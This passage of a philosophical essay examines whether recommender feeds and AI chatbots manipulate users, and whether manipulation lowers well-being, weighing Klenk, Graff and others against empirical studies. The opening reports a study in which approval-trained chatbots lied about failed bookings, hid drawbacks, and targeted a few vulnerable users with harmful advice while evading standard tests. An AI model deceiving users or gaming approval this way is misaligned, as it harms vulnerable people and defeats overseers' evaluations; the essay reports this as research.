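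Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking failed, the model learned to tell the user that it had succeeded, because users disliked hearing about errors. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers first assumed that all users would reward such behaviour. For the therapy-like conversations, they then reduced the share of users who would do so to 2 per cent, and the model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character. It encouraged their self-destructive wishes but still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

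This is very close to the example of the two headlines. The model had one objective throughout, and it gave each user good or bad advice depending on which they rewarded. Anyone who looked only at the other 98 per cent of users would have thought it trustworthy. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity also often failed to detect the change.

The experiment also suggests that the bonus for showing reasons is easier to add in a table than in practice, since a program may learn to appear to give reasons without giving them. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data, with little success. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the data. The booking assistant then stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

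The study involved no real users, and the researchers deliberately chose situations in which they expected trouble, so we can't infer from it how often commercial systems behave like this. It also tested chatbots rather than feeds. The same pattern did appear in Gemma-2, another family of models, including a version more than three times as large. Training for approval can evidently displace honest advice in a system that used to give it, so crowding out is a real tendency even if it isn't inevitable.

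### Can software grasp reasons?

Klenk has a second argument that would make all of this evidence unnecessary. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can aim to reveal reasons only if it grasps what reasons are.
2. Intelligent software agents grasp only correlations between properties.
3. Grasping correlations does not amount to grasping reasons.
4. So these agents cannot aim to reveal reasons, and any directed influence they attempt is manipulative.

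His example is a program that has learned that users aged 25 to 30 are often interested in travelling and like new experiences. It can predict that a trip to a new place will excite such a user, but not whether she has a reason to go. Most philosophers deny that a person's reasons are simply her present desires. Some think reasons are independent of desires, and others think they depend on the desires she would have on reflection. Either way, Klenk says, nobody can infer her reasons from her behaviour or that of similar people.

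The third step seems right, since a click history doesn't show whether someone can afford the trip or has a sick parent at home. The first step is more doubtful. A smoke alarm doesn't grasp anything, but its purpose is to give people a reason to leave the building, and it would be odd to say that it manipulates them. If the alarm's makers can grasp the reason on its behalf, then the makers of a feed could do the same, for instance by having editors mark the items that give readers a reason to open them.

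Klenk also applies two standards. Software needs only something like an aim for its influence to count as directed, but it must really understand reasons before it can count as trying to reveal them. If a thin, behavioural sense of "aim" is enough when arguing that software manipulates, it should also be enough when arguing that it doesn't.

The second step was plausible for the recommender systems of 2020 but is much less plausible for current language models. Someone who asks one about a job offer can expect it to list considerations on both sides, ask what matters to her and revise its advice when she mentions a sick parent. One could still argue that this is all correlation underneath, but we normally count such behavior as evidence that a person grasps reasons. In 2024, Klenk still wrote that applications like ChatGPT could not adjust their output to any goal beyond predicting text.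 That claim is in tension with his discussion, in the same article, of training models on human rankings.

The argument's remaining point is that stating reasons differs from being guided by them. Williams and colleagues asked some of their trained models to reason in writing before they answered. The models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading her situation to do so. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. So a language model can produce fluent reasons for a choice that something else explains. But whether it does depends on how a developer trained that particular model, and an argument about software in general cannot settle it.

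Klenk seems to have moved in this direction. In his 2020 chapter, he suspects that software agents' interactions with humans are "necessarily manipulative". In his 2024 article, he cites the chapter for the same result but treats it as unhelpful and something his theory should avoid. That concession is hard to reconcile with the argument from correlations, which implies that all software that influences people manipulates them.

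### Manipulation without intentions

Many readers will object that software has no intentions and so cannot manipulate anybody. On some philosophical accounts, someone who acts intentionally must be able to say what she intends, which a feed algorithm can't do. Klenk answers in the chapter that such software at least has "intention-like states, such as aims", and that these are enough for manipulation, but he says little about why.

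His later answer replaces intention with function. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of keeping customers subscribed, whatever its designer intended. Similarly, Klenk argues, YouTube's choice of the next video has the function of getting the viewer to do something, such as keep watching. The choice manipulates if revealing reasons is not part of that function. This account fits software better than one based on intentions, and it explains how Pepp's imaginary Instagram program could manipulate people even though its engineer meant no harm. It is less clear how the account applies when a feed serves several functions at once for users, advertisers and the company.

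In Jongepier and Klenk's volume, Pepp and her three colleagues also define manipulation without reference to intentions. They start from the kind of influence involved, such as influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, and add the condition that whatever exerts the influence must be there partly because it tends to have such an influence. Without that condition, the definition would cover too much. They imagine a superstitious woman, Jane, who is afraid of stepping on cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin streak of mud for one. The mud frightens her for no good reason, but it does not manipulate her, because its shape has nothing to do with her fears. The Instagram program, however, shows propaganda because propaganda keeps people watching.

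The two accounts agree about item A, provided the headline works by bypassing the passenger's judgement. They disagree about item B when it is the more popular item. For Klenk, the click-maximiser still manipulates her, because it would have shown her anything that drew more clicks. For Pepp and her colleagues it apparently does not, since the headline influences her by telling her something she needs to know. Their verdict seems more natural for this single choice, but Klenk's is more plausible as a judgement about the program and gives the passenger a reason not to rely on it.

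Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also judges manipulation by its result. He proposes that a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Applying this test requires finding out what a system's users would have chosen with better information and more thought, but not what the system aims at.

Klenk also has an account of what it is to be manipulated. In his own chapter of the 2022 volume, he argues that behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and that the injustice need not come from anything with a mind. One of his examples is a city whose underpasses are so low that they keep some citizens from the public beach. He thinks the architecture manipulates these people, which is a very broad use of the word, since most of us would say it excludes them. For feeds, he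 suggests that recommender systems may violate an entitlement to the truth by making false beliefs more likely. That would make a user's behaviour manipulated even if the software had no aims, but only if users have such an entitlement and the feed really explains what they came to believe.

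## Whether manipulation harms users, by argument and by experiment

Even if some feed algorithms manipulate their users, the users may be none the worse for it. Klenk's argument that they are worse off has three steps:

1. A manipulator does not aim to show a person her reasons for doing what he wants, so she has less opportunity to assess them.
2. With less opportunity to assess her reasons, she becomes less able to weigh up what to think and do, so she is less autonomous.
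3. Less autonomy means lower well-being.

Klenk's support for the third step depends on the theory of well-being. Many objective lists include autonomy, so on those theories losing some autonomy is bad in itself. For the other three theories he needs evidence about effects, and he cites psychological research that links a lack of autonomy to less happiness and less satisfaction with life. He claims only that manipulation is usually detrimental, and he calls this assessment preliminary.

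The first step can only be a claim about tendencies. A feed that maximises clicks may still show a passenger the news about her bus route, if that headline draws the most clicks, and she can then assess her reasons as well as anyone. A program that doesn't aim to reveal reasons will presumably reveal them less often than one that does. How much less often depends on how often the popular item is also the useful one, which we can't work out from a definition.

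Whether the feed harms the passenger also depends on what we compare it with. Without it, she might have heard nothing about her bus. Klenk writes that manipulative software is a missed chance to improve users' well-being, and that its victims may miss out on valuable parts of life. But missing a benefit is different from being harmed. A library that buys too few good novels doesn't harm its readers, although a better library would do more for them.

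The second step depends on repetition, because one evening of careless recommendations will hardly damage anyone's judgement, though ten years of them might. The third step has the most research behind it, but psychologists usually measure autonomy by asking people how free they feel. Manipulation may work so well that someone feels entirely free, in which case we can learn little about her from such research.

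### Can a manipulated person be autonomous?

Shortly before the chapter came out, Klenk criticised other philosophers for taking the second step too quickly. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), he and the communication researcher Jeff Hancock respond to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, who argued that online technologies undermine autonomy because they manipulate people. Klenk and Hancock object that this treats a factual connection as a conceptual one. We know without looking that a bachelor is unmarried, but we have to examine a bottle to find out whether it is plastic, even if most bottles are. They think any connection between manipulation and lost autonomy is of the second, factual kind.

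Their counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough, which helps people free themselves from social expectations. It reminds them of their goals, points out where convention may have shaped their choices and gives them chances to reconsider. Cordula, an enthusiastic user, drops several old friends, whose company now seems merely conventional to her, and trains for a triathlon. She responds well to reasons and endorses her new life on reflection, so she is autonomous by the usual standards. Yet Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her, because it seems to have an overpowering influence on her.

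Breakthrough is a poor example for Klenk because it does not fit his own definition of manipulation. Its designer built it to show users their reasons, and by Klenk's definition a manipulator doesn't care about doing that. A better example would be Gorin's politician, who wins votes with good arguments for a cause she doesn't care about. If she manipulates her voters, she does so without making them less able to think for themselves.

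The 2019 comment denies that manipulation always reduces autonomy, and the chapter says only that it generally does, so the two are consistent. But the comment also says that anyone who asserts the weaker connection has to test it. The chapter gives a reason to expect the connection without testing it. In his 2024 article on generative AI, Klenk wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the connection empirically and that we know very little about the impact of manipulation.

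### The gap between manipulator and user

The main difficulty is that Klenk's definition of manipulative action concerns the influencer, while well-being belongs to the person influenced. Suppose two services show two users the same twenty posts in the same order. An editor at one service picked the posts because they give readers reasons, while a program at the other picked them because they draw clicks. On Klenk's account, only the program manipulates. But both users enjoy the posts equally and have the same chance to think about them, so a hedonist, a desire theorist and a life-satisfaction theorist would all have to say that the experience was equally good for both.

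On an objective-list theory that counts respect from others as good in itself, the editor's reader has something that the other reader lacks. This argument works well between people, but Klenk admits in a footnote that it may not apply to software, which may lack whatever makes a manipulative relationship bad, such as an intention. It is also hard to see how any ranking program could respect its users. A feed in date order doesn't respect them either, so by this standard users would lose nothing if a service replaced date order with ranking.

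Klenk's account of manipulated behaviour in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) focuses instead on the person influenced and whether an injustice explains what she did. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has wronged him with lies. If he had formed the same false belief because of a bad dream, the killing would be just as terrible, but it would not be manipulated behaviour.

The injustice also has to be essential to the explanation. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher David Enoch, in which kidnappers hold a woman in a cellar with almost nothing but a piano, and she comes to love playing. An injustice put her there, but Klenk thinks she would have developed the same passion in similar circumstances without any injustice, so her love of the piano is not manipulated.

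Klenk treats careless influence as an injustice to the user, however small. This seems to mean that Daniel's mother does him a tiny injustice with her chocolate, although Klenk described his definition in 2020 as morally neutral. But his account doesn't establish that manipulation harms users. Klenk says that manipulated behaviour can serve a person's own aims, as when a nudge keeps someone who wants to live carbon-neutrally from booking a transatlantic flight. He also maintains that a manipulated person can be fully autonomous. So even if we knew that a feed had manipulated a user's behaviour, we would not know whether she was worse off.

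The gap therefore remains, but the 2022 account makes part of the problem easier to study. Researchers can ask whether users would have acted or believed differently if the feed had treated them differently. They would still need a theory of justice to judge whether the treatment was unjust, and a theory of well-being to judge whether it was bad for anyone.

### Harm as a risk to autonomy

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, offers a rival view that does not rely on manipulation. He argues that standard accounts of manipulation require an intention, which is hard to find in a company, any of its employees or an algorithm. He proposes that online influence is wrongful if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it, unless something outweighs this.

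Graff's criticism applies to Noggle's account and to the account by Susser and his colleagues. It applies less to Klenk's later view, which replaces intentions with functions. Graff's own view avoids the gap between manipulator and user because it starts from what happens to the user.

Graff thinks autonomy has at least two conditions. A person must be able to act for reasons that really are good, and the reasons she acts on must fit her wider commitments and plans. In his example, Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French. Her feed shows her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her own life, then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, and she buys two.

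The concert may be a good way to spend an evening, and Alice might even have agreed if the service had explained that her activity suggested an interest in going out more. But if this happens every week, she never learns French, and she no longer spends her evenings as she had decided to. Even if the feed revealed an excellent reason to go to every concert, she could still end up with a life she hadn't chosen. Klenk's definition misses this problem because it mentions only reasons for doing what the influencer wants.

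Graff compares this risk to asbestos. We can blame a landlord for exposing tenants to asbestos without proving that it caused a particular tenant's cancer. The comparison is useful for regulators, who can rarely trace a particular decision to a particular ranking. However, we blame the landlord only because medical research has established that asbestos causes cancer. Graff accepts that his comparison works only if people are generally better placed to exercise autonomy away from social media than on it. He argues that this is plausible because the algorithms can detect and use individual weaknesses. He also says that his examples are mostly illustrative, leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work, and calls findings about social media and self-esteem somewhat inconclusive.

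Klenk and Graff therefore need the same kind of evidence. Ideally, researchers would randomly assign some people to a feed that selects posts for engagement and others to a feed that selects posts for the reasons they reveal, then measure how well people in each group assess their reasons and how their lives go. None of the studies below does this.

### What researchers have tested

The longest of these experiments tests ranking. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied 9,386 adults for six months around the American presidential election of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that could change the posts they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. For 2,729 of them it left the platforms' own ranking in place. The others received one of five alternatives:

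- The first moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced them with posts that both sides were likely to find valuable.
- The fifth added news from credible sources on topics that interested the user.

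Taking the five alternatives together, the researchers found no effect on well-being. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and participants' ratings of their experiences on the services fell by 0.038. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. For men's heights it is about 7 centimetres, so a difference of 0.038 standard deviations would be less than 3 millimetres.

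A supporter of Klenk could fairly reply that this experiment doesn't compare manipulative feeds with non-manipulative ones. The researchers designed most of the alternative rankings to reduce hostility between the parties, and participants did not know which ranking they had. Some of the new feeds may therefore be as manipulative, on Klenk's definition, as the ones they replaced. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey.

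The results for the added news are still a little awkward for Klenk. Of the five alternatives, this one probably comes closest to giving people more reasons, but participants' ratings of their experiences fell by 0.068 standard deviations. An objective-list theorist can say that knowledge is good for people even when they don't enjoy acquiring it, but that reply is less helpful here because participants' knowledge of the news did not measurably improve.

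Another ranking experiment shows more clearly that feeds can change what people believe. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. According to the summary in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative in their political opinions. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, partly because people had begun to follow conservative activists on the algorithmic feed and kept following them afterwards.

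Some users would have held different opinions without the algorithm, which is the sort of difference Klenk's account of manipulated behaviour requires. But the experiment doesn't show whether the posts gave them good reasons to change their minds, or whether the feed wronged them. It measured engagement and politics, so it isn't evidence about well-being either.

In 2025 Milli and colleagues published an audit of engagement ranking on Twitter (now X). According to Stray and colleagues, users felt angry or sad when reading the political tweets the service recommended. The audit also concerns ranking, and momentary feelings are only a small part of well-being. Anger can also be the right response, since a tweet about a corrupt official may make a reader angry by giving her a good reason to be.

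Other studies concern use of a service as a whole. Stray and colleagues describe work by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, who repeatedly questioned people during their daily lives and found that using Twitter was correlated with lower well-being in the short term. But people may open Twitter because they already feel low. An experiment in which people deactivate their accounts, like Allcott and colleagues' 2025 study of Facebook and Instagram, avoids that problem. However, someone who leaves Facebook loses the ranking, the advertisements and posts from friends and family all at once, and regains the time she spent there. Even a large improvement in her mood would not show that the ranking had harmed her, let alone that manipulation had.

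Only one of these studies tries to measure exposure to manipulative design. In *Mapping Social Media Dependency*, Schokkenbroek, Rebrean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 873 adults in the European Union. They distinguished functional dependency, or relying on social media to meet needs such as contact with friends, from psychological dependency, or compulsive use. They showed each participant examples of two of thirteen designs that prolong use, such as endless scrolling, and asked how often she encountered them.

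People who reported more exposure were slightly more dependent. The correlation was 0.110 for psychological dependency and 0.085 for functional dependency, so exposure accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in each. When the researchers sorted participants into five types of user and controlled for age, motives and other factors, exposure did not help predict a person's type.

The survey also measured how people's lives were going, covering satisfaction, social activity and health. The correlation between this measure and exposure was -0.031, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the closest thing here to a direct comparison of manipulation and well-being, but it is weak evidence. The survey asked about only two designs, so its measure of exposure is rough, which tends to make correlations look smaller than they are. People may also fail to notice the designs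 that affect them most. Schokkenbroek and colleagues also count a design as manipulative because it prolongs use or undermines choice, whereas for Klenk the answer depends on why the company chose it.

These studies give no good evidence that manipulation in Klenk's sense lowers well-being, but they don't refute him either. They make it unlikely that the ranking changes Stray and colleagues tried would make the average desktop user much happier.

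### Consequences for design and law

Klenk cautiously concludes from his argument that a non-manipulative method is preferable if it would achieve the same goal as efficiently and as safely, and that choosing the manipulative one instead is to some degree a moral failing. This rule is easy to accept but demands little. It doesn't apply, for example, when a lurid headline draws more readers than an informative one, because the informative headline is then less efficient at getting clicks.

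The rule would apply more often if platforms could change their ranking without losing engagement, and sometimes they can. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a company can't assume its present ranking is the most engaging one available. Klenk's rule would also be more demanding if "efficiently" referred to what users want from a service, but he doesn't say it does.

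A designer who wants to follow the rule first has to recognise manipulation. The test Klenk suggested in 2024 is meant to help by comparing what a system shows with what an honest adviser would have shown. He adds that designers should keep monitoring a system after release, because it may begin to manipulate people only as it learns from them. The test doesn't measure how much harm a system does, and someone still has to decide what would count as revealing reasons to a particular user.

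That decision worries the philosopher Ulrik Franke. He draws on Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative liberty, freedom from external constraints, and positive liberty, living as one's "higher self" would. Berlin thought promoting positive liberty was risky because officials can claim to know what people's higher selves want and then impose it on them. Franke fears that rules against manipulation could lead to the same kind of imposition if they require companies to improve users' decisions by revealing reasons to them.

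Klenk (2024), in *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency*, replies that revealing reasons mostly means giving people information they can use. A bank might tell a customer, accurately, that an algorithm's output determines her credit rating. If she doesn't know what a credit rating is, this gives her no reason to do anything. The bank would explain this better by telling her which options she has, and negative liberty requires that too. Klenk adds that his view concerns how people form their beliefs and desires, not which ones they should have, and that calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether anyone should ban it.

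The reply works well for the bank, which has a limited set of facts to explain. It is less convincing for a feed, where almost any post could give somebody a reason for something, and whoever ranks the posts has to judge which reasons matter most. Klenk also denies that his view aims to cultivate a more autonomous self. His denial is fair as a claim about what manipulation is, but the chapter's case that manipulation is bad for people depends on autonomy, so a regulator who relied on that case would find Franke's problem harder to avoid.

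The EU's AI Act bans much less than what Klenk would call manipulation. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. Klenk's definition requires neither distortion nor harm, and it includes unsuccessful attempts. A program that shows a passenger useful news about her bus only because the headline draws clicks would be manipulative on his account but would not fall under the ban.

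The Act makes harm a separate condition, which avoids the step Klenk finds hardest to support but requires someone to prove the harm. Small average effects like those in the ranking experiment would not be enough to prove it, but they would not rule out a violation either, because a system can seriously harm a few people without changing the average much. Williams and colleagues' chatbot, for example, gave bad advice to only a few of its simulated users.
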